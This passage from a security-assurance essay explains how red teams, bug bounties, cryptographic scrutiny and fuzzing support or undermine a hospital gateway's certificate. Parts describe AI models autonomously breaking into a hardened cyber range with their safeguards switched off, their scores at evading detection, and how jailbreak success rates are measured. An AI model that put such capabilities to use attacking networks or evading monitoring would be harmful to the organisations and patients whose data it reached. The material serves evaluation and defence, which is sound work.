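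When the team finds real flaws, the planted ones also help estimate how many it missed. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed this method for ordinary software bugs in the early 1970s. If the team finds six of the ten planted flaws and three real ones, and both kinds are equally hard to find, the three are about 60% of the real flaws. The gateway probably had five, so about two remain. If the real flaws are harder to find, more than two remain.

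### The Zero Energy test

Planting a flaw tests a team on problems that somebody already knows how to solve. In late 2026, a British test without planted flaws showed how much a null result can depend on who attacks the system.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced AI models, sometimes on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into by itself. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. The range's builders had included a route for models to find.

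Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range so far, contained no such route. It imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separately managed groups of Windows accounts and machines, for corporate, management and research use. The protections included a special workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches each machine for attacks.

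Each model started with network access but no login, on a computer loaded with standard attack tools. Its goal was to recover the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the research group's main administrator account, which would give it control of the group's Windows machines. The models received no guidance beyond this objective.

AISI tested three OpenAI models with these results:

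| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

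Both Astra models did original research. According to AISI's technical report, which Zorz quotes, they formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. A test that only checked the network against known attacks could easily have missed whatever they found.

The test's most awkward limit is that the range's router was misconfigured, which let a model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network. The models could therefore reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines at the edge. AISI treats this as if the attacker already had a foothold, so the results don't show that the models could have got in from the internet. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version will separately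 test attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start inside it.

The router mistake is also informative for a certifier because specialists built the network and others reviewed the design, yet it still contained an unintended opening. Real networks have mistakes like this too, and a design review won't necessarily find one that someone makes later when setting up the equipment.

The range had automatic protection, but no person or AI responded to alarms, so the test can't show whether the models would have escaped notice. There is some reason to doubt that they would have. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September evaluation by the security company Irregular, found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all of the exercises in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 85%. In the exercises in avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. A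 hospital that monitors its network might therefore stop an attack that a hospital with the same gateway but no monitoring would miss.

AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that normally make them refuse to help with hacking. The results therefore show what the models can do, but the models should refuse a member of the public who asked for the same attack. The network also limits the results. It was small and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search. One Windows protection for stored passwords was off for technical reasons, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onward.

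KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports the NCSC's view that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The NCSC thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of its basic standards. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human helper could improve on them.

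### A null result belongs to the attacker who produced it

Suppose AISI had finished Zero Energy in the summer and tested it only with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July. The null result might have persuaded a certifier, because Sol was a capable attacker and specialists had hardened the network. More attempts with Sol would have made the statistics look better without making the network safer. After 300 failures, the rule of three would have put Sol's chance of success on the next attempt below 1%, but GPT-6 Astra could still have got in on every completed run.

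The 300 failures would be good evidence about Sol but weak evidence about another attacker, because each attempt would probably fail for the same reason. Repeated evaluations that share a blind spot provide much less evidence than the same number of independent ones. The conclusion about Sol would also hold only for the budget and instructions it had. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different prompts.

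A shorter time limit alone could have changed the verdict on the stronger models. Since GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, at least six of its eleven successes needed at least that long. A tester who stopped every run after a day would have recorded those six as failures. GPT-6.2 Astra would have failed at least half of its runs under a limit of fifteen hours. Someone told only that "the model failed in most runs" would not know that it could have succeeded with more time.

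Irregular's evaluation produced a null result for GPT-6 Astra, one of the models that later succeeded. It found that the model could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets but did not successfully attack fully hardened ones. The later success doesn't contradict this, because Irregular used different targets and Zero Energy's router gave the models a head start. But a certifier who had read Irregular's report as "this model cannot break into hardened networks" would have been too confident by December.

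The gateway's certifier can use the Common Criteria table to work out whether the 13-point claim covers an attacker with such a model. An attack that takes 15.4 hours scores 0 for time. Running the model and its tools might need a proficient user, which adds 3 points. OpenAI gives the version with fewer restrictions only to approved security users, as Thesis9 explains, so an evaluator might treat it as bespoke equipment, which adds 7. If the attacker otherwise needs only public documents and a second-hand unit, the total stays at 10. That is within the 13 points, so the claim covers this attacker, and a red team without a comparable model hasn't tested it.

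The score will probably fall before the certificate expires. KBY Technologies reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's safeguards, trail the leading ones by about four to six months. The NCSC expects open-weight models to have comparable hacking ability during 2027. The model would then count as standard equipment, and the same attack would score 3. A twelve-month certificate signed in December 2026 has to allow for this, either by testing with the strongest model available at signing or by requiring a new test when a much stronger one appears.

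### When attack success rates can be compared

Red teams increasingly report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked. Developers compare these rates, for example to show that a new version is safer than the last. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of these comparisons don't support the conclusions people draw from them. Its examples concern jailbreaks, which word or alter a request so that an AI model complies when it should refuse.

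Chouldechova and colleagues start with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. The difference is a fact about those patients. To call the new treatment better, a doctor has to generalise to other patients and assume that survival is what matters, ignoring side effects and cost. If the trial had compared two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other, no sample would have been large enough to make the comparison valid. Medical researchers would notice that mistake at once, but the paper finds similar ones in published jailbreak studies.

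A meaningful comparison of two attack success rates must meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, meaning the rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing. To check this, a tester has to state what counts as success, the range of harmful goals the attacks represent, and the attacker's resources and information. If one team had the source code and the other didn't, their success rates measure different things.

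Differences in the number of tries are easy to overlook. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every non-refusal counts as a success for the attacker, the success rates are 8.5% and 41%, a large improvement. But if the attacker can try each request twenty times, and each try has an independent chance of working, the rates become 1 − 0.915²⁰, or 83%, for Astra and almost 100% for Sol. Astra is still better, but the improvement makes little difference against an attacker who can keep trying.

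Repeated tries at the same request may not be independent. If 8.5% of the requests always work on Astra and the rest never do, twenty tries give the same 8.5% as one. The average success rate for a single try therefore doesn't determine how well a persistent attacker will do, and the tester has to look at each request separately. In an experiment with 100 harmful requests, Chouldechova and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random. The average success rate for a single try stayed mostly flat until the highest settings, but individual requests' chances of success changed a lot.

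The second condition is measurement validity, meaning the test must measure what it is supposed to measure. The judge that decides whether each attack succeeded is often another program. A crude judge might look for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and count every other answer as a success. Suppose two models each give real help in 5 of 100 attacks. The first refuses the other 95 in standard words, while the second refuses 65 in standard words and answers 30 with harmless nonsense. The crude judge would report success rates of 5% and 35%, although the two models were equally safe against these attacks.

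Judging answers accurately against a definition of harm doesn't help if the definition is bad. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a tester who counts an answer as harmful whenever it contains the word "hibiscus". Anyone could apply that rule without error, but the result wouldn't measure safety.

OpenAI's comparison uses the same tests for both models, which avoids a common problem. But the company chose the tests, and it had already worked on fixing jailbreaks found by its automated red-teaming. If the tests resemble those jailbreaks, the 91.5% mainly shows that the fixes worked. An adaptive attacker would look for a new jailbreak, and the 91.5% may be a poor guide to the chance of finding one.

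The gateway's developer may also compare red-team results from year to year. Suppose last year's team completed three of ten agreed tasks, such as reading a patient record without a login, and this year's team completed none. The product may have improved, or this year's team may be worse. The certifier can check by having the new team attack last year's version too, without telling it what the first team found. If the new team breaks into the old version but not the new one, the product has probably improved. If it breaks into neither, it has missed flaws that another team found with the same budget, and its null result on the new version should count for very little.

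## Bug bounties, public contests and long expert scrutiny

A red team has a limited number of people and ideas. A developer can bring in more of both with a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for flaws they find in a product. The developer publishes the scope (the products and kinds of attack that qualify) and the payment for each level of severity. Anyone who finds a flaw sends in a report with instructions for reproducing it. The developer checks the report, pays the first person who reported the flaw, usually pays nothing for duplicates, and fixes the product. Many companies use a platform such as HackerOne, which administers bounties for hundreds of clients.

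Suppose the gateway's developer has run a bounty for two years, with a top prize of $50,000 for a way past the login page, and nobody has claimed it. An unclaimed prize is as ambiguous as a record with no observed attacks, but a bounty produces more data. The certifier should request the following.

| Data | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Prize levels and their dates | They limit how much work a search could repay |
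| Scope | Few people look for flaws that earn nothing |
| Active searchers | People who registered and never started add no evidence |
| Hours spent | Few developers record them, but a survey of searchers gives a rough figure |
| Valid reports over time | A decline can mean fewer flaws or fewer searchers |
| Duplicates | Overlap between searchers helps in estimating how many flaws are left |
| Time to repair | Attackers can use a reported flaw until hospitals install the fix |

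### What an unclaimed prize implies

Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed measuring a system's security by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw in it. If someone sells an exploit for $5,000, the cost to break is at most $5,000. To get a lower limit, the developer pays a fixed reward for every distinct flaw reported and repairs each one until the reports stop. The cost to break should then be at least the reward, because anyone who could find another flaw for less would have a reason to report it.

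Schechter also suggested starting with a low reward and raising it. A searcher who holds out for a higher reward risks losing it to someone who reports the flaw first, so the developer rarely has to overpay. In *Bug Auctions*, Ozment treated this scheme as an auction and used auction theory to make it cheaper and harder to manipulate.

The certifier can compare the resulting price with what an attacker stands to gain. In Schechter's example, a system that costs $1,000 to break can protect $100 from a thief only if the thief can't spread that cost over ten or more thefts. An attacker could spread the cost of breaking the gateway, because one exploit might work at 400 hospitals. If a criminal expected to make $10,000 from each, the exploit would be worth up to $4 million to him, eighty times the top prize.

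Schechter's lower limit holds only if searchers know about the offer, have a unit to test, expect to be paid and cannot earn more elsewhere. Few searchers may hear of an offer for a product with 400 customers. Those who do may doubt they will be paid, because a faster rival could report the flaw first or the developer could rule it out of scope. And if a criminal pays $500,000 for the exploit, the prize stays unclaimed even though somebody has found a flaw.

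Even when all these conditions hold, the price may not support the certificate's claim. Suppose one expert in ten would find the gateway's remaining flaw in two months, or about 320 hours. At $125 an hour, each search costs $40,000, and finding the flaw takes ten searches on average, or $400,000. A $50,000 prize would not justify starting a search. Schechter's lower limit is then correct, since the cost to break is above $50,000. But the certificate's claim that no expert can get in with two months' work is false, because one in ten can.

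### The case against cracking contests

The $125 rate comes from Schneier (1998) in *Crypto-Gram*. He criticized offering a prize for defeating a product and then advertising that nobody had won. Bramah's 200-guinea prize was an early example.

His first complaint was that the rules are usually unfair. A real attacker may know the whole design and can exploit any weakness, while a contestant often gets one encrypted file and no description of the method. In the mid-1980s the designers of the FEAL cipher offered a prize for decrypting a single message. Nobody won, but cryptographers later broke FEAL repeatedly with several techniques.

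Schneier also pointed out that nobody controls the analysis. Ten contestants working 100 hours each may not provide 1,000 hours of scrutiny, because they may all try the same things and some may be incompetent. His final objection was that the pay is poor. A $10,000 prize covers two weeks of an expert's time at his rate, payment isn't guaranteed, and skilled people can earn a fee or publish a paper instead. He compared a contest to offering $10,000 to anyone who could steal a book from his house. A burglar who got in might look around, leave the book, and come back when there was something more valuable to take.

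A well-run bounty avoids most of the first problem because searchers can examine the actual product and report any flaw in scope. The other two problems remain, so the certifier needs to ask how many people actively searched and for how many hours.

Schneier made an exception for the contests run by the company RSA, which offered prizes for factoring large numbers, because its cipher is secure only if factoring them is hard. Schechter cites the same prizes, of up to $200,000, as a reassuring lower limit on the cost of breaking RSA. Schneier thought the contests worked because researchers were already interested in factoring, and the prizes only drew attention to it. His explanation is more convincing, because if mathematicians would have worked on the problem for years anyway, the prize money greatly understates the effort that failed. The certifier should therefore consider that effort rather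 than the size of the prize.

### Why searchers leave and new ones matter

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied how people behave in real bug bounties. They collected dated records of the rewards that 35 public HackerOne programmes paid between the platform's start in late 2013 and February 2016.

Most programmes had a burst of discoveries within weeks of launch, followed by a slow decline. On average, the rate of discovery fell in proportion to t^−0.4, where t is the time since launch, so the tenth week produced about 40% as many valid reports as the first. If the rate keeps falling this way, the total grows as t^0.6 and never levels off. A programme that paid for 30 flaws in its first year could expect about 15 more in its second. Individual programmes varied a lot, and Twitter's reports came in at an almost constant rate.

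The decline came partly from searchers moving on. Within one programme, rewards grew as a person found more flaws, but the chance of finding another fell faster. On the study's fitted curves, the expected payoff for a searcher who stays in one programme falls by about two thirds between the first flaw and the tenth, while for one who moves between programmes it rises by about half. New programmes drew people away from old ones, and in the basic model each launch was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month at every existing programme. Reports to the gateway's bounty might therefore fall only because another company has just launched its own.

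Newcomers matter because each person has particular skills and habits of thought. A searcher who has found the flaws those skills and habits can reveal will find few others, while a newcomer may quickly spot one. Maillart and colleagues found that the number of flaws found grew as the number of searchers to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many searchers had slightly more than twice as many discoveries. They advise developers to spend money on recruiting new searchers rather than keeping existing ones.

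This is a correlation, and the causation may partly run the other way, since a product full of easy flaws will attract more searchers. The data also cover only rewarded searches, so they omit the people who searched and found nothing, which is what a certifier most needs to know about. Still, the study gives good reason to prefer a bounty that stopped turning up flaws while 50 new people were searching over one that stopped with the same five regulars.

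### Estimating the flaws left from overlap

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging and releasing them, and counting how many fish in a second catch are tagged. This method, called capture-recapture, can also estimate the number of flaws in a system.

Suppose two groups separately examine the same version of the gateway. Each reports 12 flaws, and 8 of these are on both lists, so together they have found 16. The second group found two-thirds of the first group's flaws. If it also found two-thirds of the flaws the first group missed, its 12 flaws are two-thirds of the total, so the total is 18.

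> Estimated total = first group's findings × second group's findings ÷ findings in common = 12 × 12 ÷ 8 = 18

The certifier would conclude that about two flaws remain. The calculation resembles Mills's method but uses the first group's findings in place of the planted flaws.

The formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose the gateway has 8 easy flaws, which any competent group will find, and 40 obscure ones, of which each group finds 4. There is a 64% chance that the two groups' obscure flaws are all different. In that case each group again reports 12 flaws, with 8 in common, and the formula gives 18. But the real total is 48, and neither group has found 32 of them. The easy flaws create most of the overlap, which makes both groups look more thorough than they are. The certifier should therefore usually treat the estimate as a minimum.

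Specialists can cause the opposite error. If one group tests mainly web pages and the other mainly the update mechanism, they will share few findings and the estimate will be too high. Separate estimates for each part of the product are better. The developer also has to leave the flaws in the test version until both groups have finished, because neither group can rediscover a repaired flaw. If both groups find nothing, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, so it can't help a certifier interpret the result.

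### How AI changed the reports

Since 2025, AI tools have changed the number and quality of bounty reports. The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. During 2025, the project received a large and growing number of long, plausible reports of flaws that didn't exist, known as "AI slop".

Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, tried several remedies. According to LWN, a news site about free software, he added a form asking whether the reporter had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. Banned users could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. The project decided in January 2026 to end its bounty, and it shut the programme down completely on 1 February (Stenberg, *High-Quality Chaos*, 2026).

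In March curl went back to taking reports through HackerOne, and the slop had gone. By April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% of them described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. Almost all the reports showed signs of AI use. In a May post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg put the volume at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one report a day. He mainly credits better tools, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, and maintainers of other widely used free software reported the same change.

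Stenberg does not mention bringing back the payments, so people may have been reporting these flaws without pay. If so, finding a flaw in curl had come to take so little effort that the old rewards no longer indicate how hard it is. The same may be true of the gateway, so a prize that went unclaimed throughout 2025 is weak evidence that people with 2026 tools would fail to find a flaw in it.

AI also makes duplicates harder to interpret. Stenberg notices very detailed duplicates that people working without AI could not have produced. If two groups use the same model, they may find the same flaws and miss the same ones, and capture-recapture will then underestimate how many remain. The certifier should ask which tools each searcher used and compare groups that used different ones.

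It isn't clear whether the flood will end. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has predicted that people will be able to find all the defects in software, since their number is finite. Stenberg is less sure, because developers keep introducing flaws when they fix bugs and add features. A developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, replied to Stenberg's post that some of the bugs now being found in HAProxy were over ten years old, and wondered how many of them attackers had already found and were waiting to use.

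### Why cryptographers trust years of attack

Cryptographers have long treated survival under expert attack as the main evidence that a cipher is secure. They can prove some results, but usually only by assuming that a certain mathematical problem is hard. Schneier argued in 1998 that people trusted ciphers such as RSA because experts had spent years or decades trying to break them, and that no contest could replace that scrutiny.

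Years without an observed attack are better evidence of security for a famous cipher than for the hospital gateway. Anyone can read the cipher's complete design, which stays the same for decades. Researchers gain a reputation by publishing even a partial attack, so they have a reason to look for attacks and report them. The number of serious attempts and the detection probability in the silence formula are therefore both high, at least for academic attackers. Detection is less likely if an intelligence agency breaks the cipher, because it would not publish the result.

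Failed attacks are limited evidence of security because experts can miss a flaw that exists, as happened with SIKE. SIKE let two computers agree on a secret key and was meant to resist quantum computers, which could break most older methods of doing so. It grew out of a 2011 proposal by David Jao and Luca De Feo. In early July 2022 NIST, the US standards agency, kept it under consideration as a possible future standard. At the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium published an attack that recovered a SIKE key in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor.

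In SIKE, each computer takes a secret path from one elliptic curve to another. It publishes the curve where the path ends and shows where the path sends certain agreed points, because the other computer needs them to work out the shared key. Finding the path from the end curve alone still appears to be hard. But Castryck and Decru used the extra points and a theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997 to test guesses about small parts of the path. This let them recover the secret piece by piece, as Hobbs had done with the sliders.

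Microsoft had offered $50,000 for breaking a deliberately small version of SIKE, and the new attack broke it in minutes. The prize had gone unclaimed because the people studying SIKE lacked the right idea, and a larger prize might not have helped them find it. The attack used a theorem older than the scheme. Jao said afterwards that there is much deep work in the mathematical literature that cryptographers don't understand well. Some researchers had already suspected that the extra points were a weakness, and in 2017 Christophe Petit used them to attack variants of the scheme. A certifier who counted the eleven years of scrutiny as evidence of security should also have considered that warning.

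### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

The findings of December 2026 concern cryptography that already protects the internet, whereas SIKE was new and little used. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US agencies announced on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, the newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

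Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". Both companies had told the US government and plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's NCSC, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use.

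The companies did not name the algorithms or the models, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They haven't published what resources an attack would take, so the gateway's certifier can't score an attack on the Common Criteria table or decide whether it comes within 13 points.

*AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the weakness affects a weaker version of elliptic-curve cryptography. Elliptic-curve cryptography dates from the 1980s and protects web browsing, messaging and banking apps. It uses elliptic curves differently from SIKE, and the 2022 attack did not affect it. According to the same report, Anthropic had known of the weakness since at least October and OpenAI replicated it in November. If OpenAI's researchers already knew there was something to find,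 the second discovery is less independent than the word "separately" suggests.

On 3 December, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certification authorities that use P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, to sign websites' digital credentials. Google did not say that anyone had broken P-256, and the NSA's guidance also tells operators to remove several common methods without describing them as broken. The gateway's certifier still can't ignore the date, because it falls within the certificate's twelve months. If the login page depends on such an authority, hospital staff who use Chrome will see a full-page warning.

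Both companies say these findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, because the standards rest on different mathematics. Separate research concerns two of those standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattices. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that one describes a better way for a future quantum computer to attack the two standards, while the other three support their security. The attack would need far more operations than there are atoms in the universe, but Anthropic wrote that the results lowered its long-term confidence in lattices of this kind.

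### Did scrutiny fail?

As with the gateway's record, many years without a reported flaw rule out easily found flaws much better than obscure ones. The December findings can be read as a failure of long scrutiny, because if the elliptic-curve report is right, experts missed the weakness for about forty years. But if human researchers had only a 1% chance each year of finding it, it had a 67% chance of staying hidden that long. Better searchers could then find it within months.

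The other reading is that scrutiny worked as soon as the searchers improved. The companies that found the weaknesses reported them, and a replacement was ready because cryptographers had been testing post-quantum methods for years. This is the view in the joint statement, which describes such tests as good practice because systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them".

The second reading is a fair defence of the practice, but it doesn't restore the value of the old evidence. Nobody has reported that attackers used the weaknesses first, but that is also weak evidence, because decrypting copied traffic leaves no trace on the victim's network. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Switching to a better cipher will not protect the patient records they have already copied.

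Switching to a newer cipher also means relying on one that has had less scrutiny. Schneier (1999), in *Crypto-Gram*, compared choosing a novel cipher over a long-tested one to prescribing tortilla-chip powder instead of antibiotics. Experts have studied the lattice standards for years, but not as much as elliptic curves. Google recommends a hybrid for key agreement that combines an elliptic-curve method with ML-KEM. This is the sensible choice for the gateway because an attacker would have to break both methods. The certifier should require the hybrid in the next version and ask whether anyone has used the strongest available AI models to try to break it.

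The absence of published attacks on ciphers may become harder to interpret. Alspach (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk*, relays reports that Google largely halted its cryptography research in November, that Anthropic's had been in a "holding pattern" since October, and that OpenAI stopped some of its work at the NSA's request. The NSA is also reportedly considering requiring researchers to submit significant AI-assisted findings to it first. Such a rule might keep dangerous methods from criminals, but it would also make certifiers less likely to hear about a break. A year without a published attack would then be weaker evidence of security than it was in 2025, and certifying bodies would need a confidential way to ask the NSA or its counterparts what they know.

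## Tests that do not depend on an attacker's ideas

Red teams, bounty hunters and cryptographers can all miss a flaw because none of them thinks of the right attack, as happened with SIKE. The result of adversary-independent testing does not depend on anyone having attacked the system or thought of the right attack. A laboratory can search broadly for flaws without choosing an attack in advance. A developer can build the product so that a whole class of flaw cannot occur, and testers can confirm this. For a few systems, officials can check that the final result is right, whether or not anyone attacked.

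### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes or other misbehaviour. Miller and colleagues proposed it in 1990, according to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025). A fuzzer for the gateway might take a valid login message, change a few bytes at random, send it, and repeat this a thousand times a second. Many fuzzers also record which code each input reached, and make further changes to the inputs that reached new code. Some errors don't cause a crash, so testers often add a sanitizer, extra code that stops the program when it does something forbidden, such as reading memory it shouldn't.

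Some certification schemes already use fuzzing. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helped certify medical devices under part of IEC 62443. The scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much risk could remain. Individual testers decided when to stop, relying mostly on experience.

### Estimating what the fuzzer has not yet seen

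Böhme thinks testers can do better by borrowing a method from ecology, which he describes in *STADS* (Böhme 2018). In one survey, 102 researchers spent 66 person-years collecting 129,494 insects and other arthropods from half a hectare of rainforest. They found 6,144 species and knew they had missed others. Ecologists have ways to estimate how many species a survey has missed. In Böhme's version, each input counts as an animal, and each behaviour of the program, such as a particular path through the code, counts as a species.

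The simplest estimate is named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

> Chance that the next input shows something new ≈ number of behaviours seen exactly once ÷ number of inputs so far

If the gateway's fuzzer has run a million inputs and 20 behaviours have each appeared exactly once, the chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is about 20 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.00002.

This is because any one of the million inputs, if it had come last, would have shown something new only if no other input had shown the same behaviour. That is true of just 20 of them, so the chance that the next input will show something new is about 20 in a million.

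If none of the million inputs caused a crash, any crash would be a new behaviour, so the chance that the next input causes one is also at most about 0.00002. At a thousand inputs a second, the fuzzer is still finding a new behaviour about every 50 seconds, so the tester should let it run. The rule of three gives a tighter limit on the chance of a crash, 0.000003, but it uses only the fact that nothing crashed, while the Good–Turing estimate also shows whether the fuzzer is still finding new behaviours.

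Böhme tried the method on libjpeg-turbo, a program that many browsers use to read images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had seen 447 paths exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours it was less than one in a million. By then the fuzzer seemed to have found 98% of the paths it could reach, and Böhme suggests that a tester should probably stop. But that figure implied only about 110 paths were left, and the fuzzer found roughly 300 more over the next six days, none of which caused a crash.

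One likely reason for the low estimate is that the fuzzer bases new inputs on earlier ones, while the formula assumes that it generates every input in the same way. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this problem adaptive bias. The chance of finding a particular error rises during the test, so they developed new estimates that account for this increase.

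The formula can also give a figure that is much too high, because one input may run hundreds of new pieces of code at once. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) describe an imaginary program whose 100th input enters an unexplored area. The number of pieces of code seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by the 100 inputs gives 10.21, which cannot be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that ran at least one such piece. Three of the 100 did, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, their method reduced the typical error to a fifth of its previous size and the time testers would waste by stopping too late to a seventh. A certifier should worry more about adaptive bias, because it makes the estimate too low and can let an insecure product through, while an estimate that is too high only wastes time.

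### Why the estimate does not cover an attacker

The estimate covers only the inputs that this fuzzer generates. Suppose the gateway rejects any message that doesn't start with a certain eight-byte code, and the fuzzer never produces that code. All million inputs get the same rejection, no behaviour appears exactly once, and the estimated chance of finding something new is zero. An attacker who has read the manual can include the code and reach software that nobody has tested. Böhme compares this to a survey of the world's rainforests that leaves out Madagascar, which has many species found nowhere else.

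The certifier should therefore ask which parts of the code the fuzzer reached. Even full coverage is limited evidence of security, because a line of code can run correctly a million times and fail on an input the fuzzer never tried.

A fuzzer also has to detect a failure when it causes one. If it entered the master password that the developer left in the gateway, the software would log it in normally and no sanitizer would report an error. Böhme gives a real example of harmful behaviour that looked normal, in Markup, a picture editor that Google added to Android in 2018. When a user cropped a picture, perhaps to hide a credit card number, Markup left the cropped-out part in the file, which researchers discovered in 2023. No test would have reported this unless someone had first specified that cropping must delete the data. Planted flaws can show which failures a fuzzer detects, just as they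 can test a red team.

Böhme's estimate applies to an attacker who has a similar fuzzer and no more resources than the tester, but the certifier must also allow for how many inputs that attacker can run. The gateway's claim covers an expert with two months. On one machine, at a thousand inputs a second, she can run about 5 billion. Böhme mentions a client who might demand that each input have at most a one in 100 million chance of revealing a new behaviour. At that rate, she could expect to see up to about 50 new behaviours, although most would be harmless.

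To bring the estimated chance of any new behaviour below 5%, the laboratory would have to run twenty times as many inputs as the expert and finish with at most one behaviour that had appeared only once. This would take 40 months on one machine or one month on 40 machines, which a laboratory could afford.

### The rising cost of new discoveries

An attacker might have more machines than the laboratory. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) used recorded tests of almost 300 programs to study how much this helps. They found that doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same flaws again, but that a tester has to keep multiplying the number of machines to find new flaws at a steady rate.

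Suppose the easiest flaw turns up once in a million inputs, the next once in two million, the next once in four million, and so on. Doubling the number of inputs then uncovers roughly one more flaw. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines until it stops finding flaws. It then uses 100 times as many machines for a month, finds five more flaws and repairs them. By their rule, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines, to find five more in a month.

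This reassures a certifier whose laboratory has already fuzzed the product heavily, but the rule has limits. Böhme and Falk simulated extra machines by speeding up the clock on recorded tests, and assumed machines could share discoveries instantly. *UltraFuzz* (2020) reports experiments in which well-coordinated machines sped up fuzzing more than in proportion to their number, and suggests that this may undermine the rule.

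The rule also assumes that everyone uses the same fuzzer. Practitioners who commented on the study pointed out that better ways of generating inputs can reduce the effort needed for a discovery by orders of magnitude. The record numbers of software fixes in 2026 came after AI tools improved the search. Like the red team's report, the fuzzing report should therefore name the tools used, so that the laboratory can repeat the test when much better ones appear.

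### Statistical leakage tests for chips

A chip can leak a secret even when all its outputs are correct. The time it takes, the power it uses and the radio waves it emits may depend on the data inside it. Suppose a device checks a password one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake. A guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to fail, so an attacker can find that letter and then work on the next. For a password of eight lowercase letters, the attacker needs at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses instead of 26⁸, or about 209 billion.

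Laboratories can try the known methods of recovering a key from measurements of a chip's power use, but an attacker may have a better one. A statistical leakage test looks for any dependence of the measurements on the data being processed, without trying to recover the key. Engineers at Cryptography Research proposed a common version in 2011. The tester has the chip encrypt one fixed message thousands of times and thousands of random messages, in a mixed order and with the same key, while recording the chip's power use at many moments during each encryption. If power use doesn't depend on the data, the two groups should have the same average at every moment, apart from noise.

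The tester compares them by calculating

> t = difference between the two averages ÷ √(variance₁/n₁ + variance₂/n₂)

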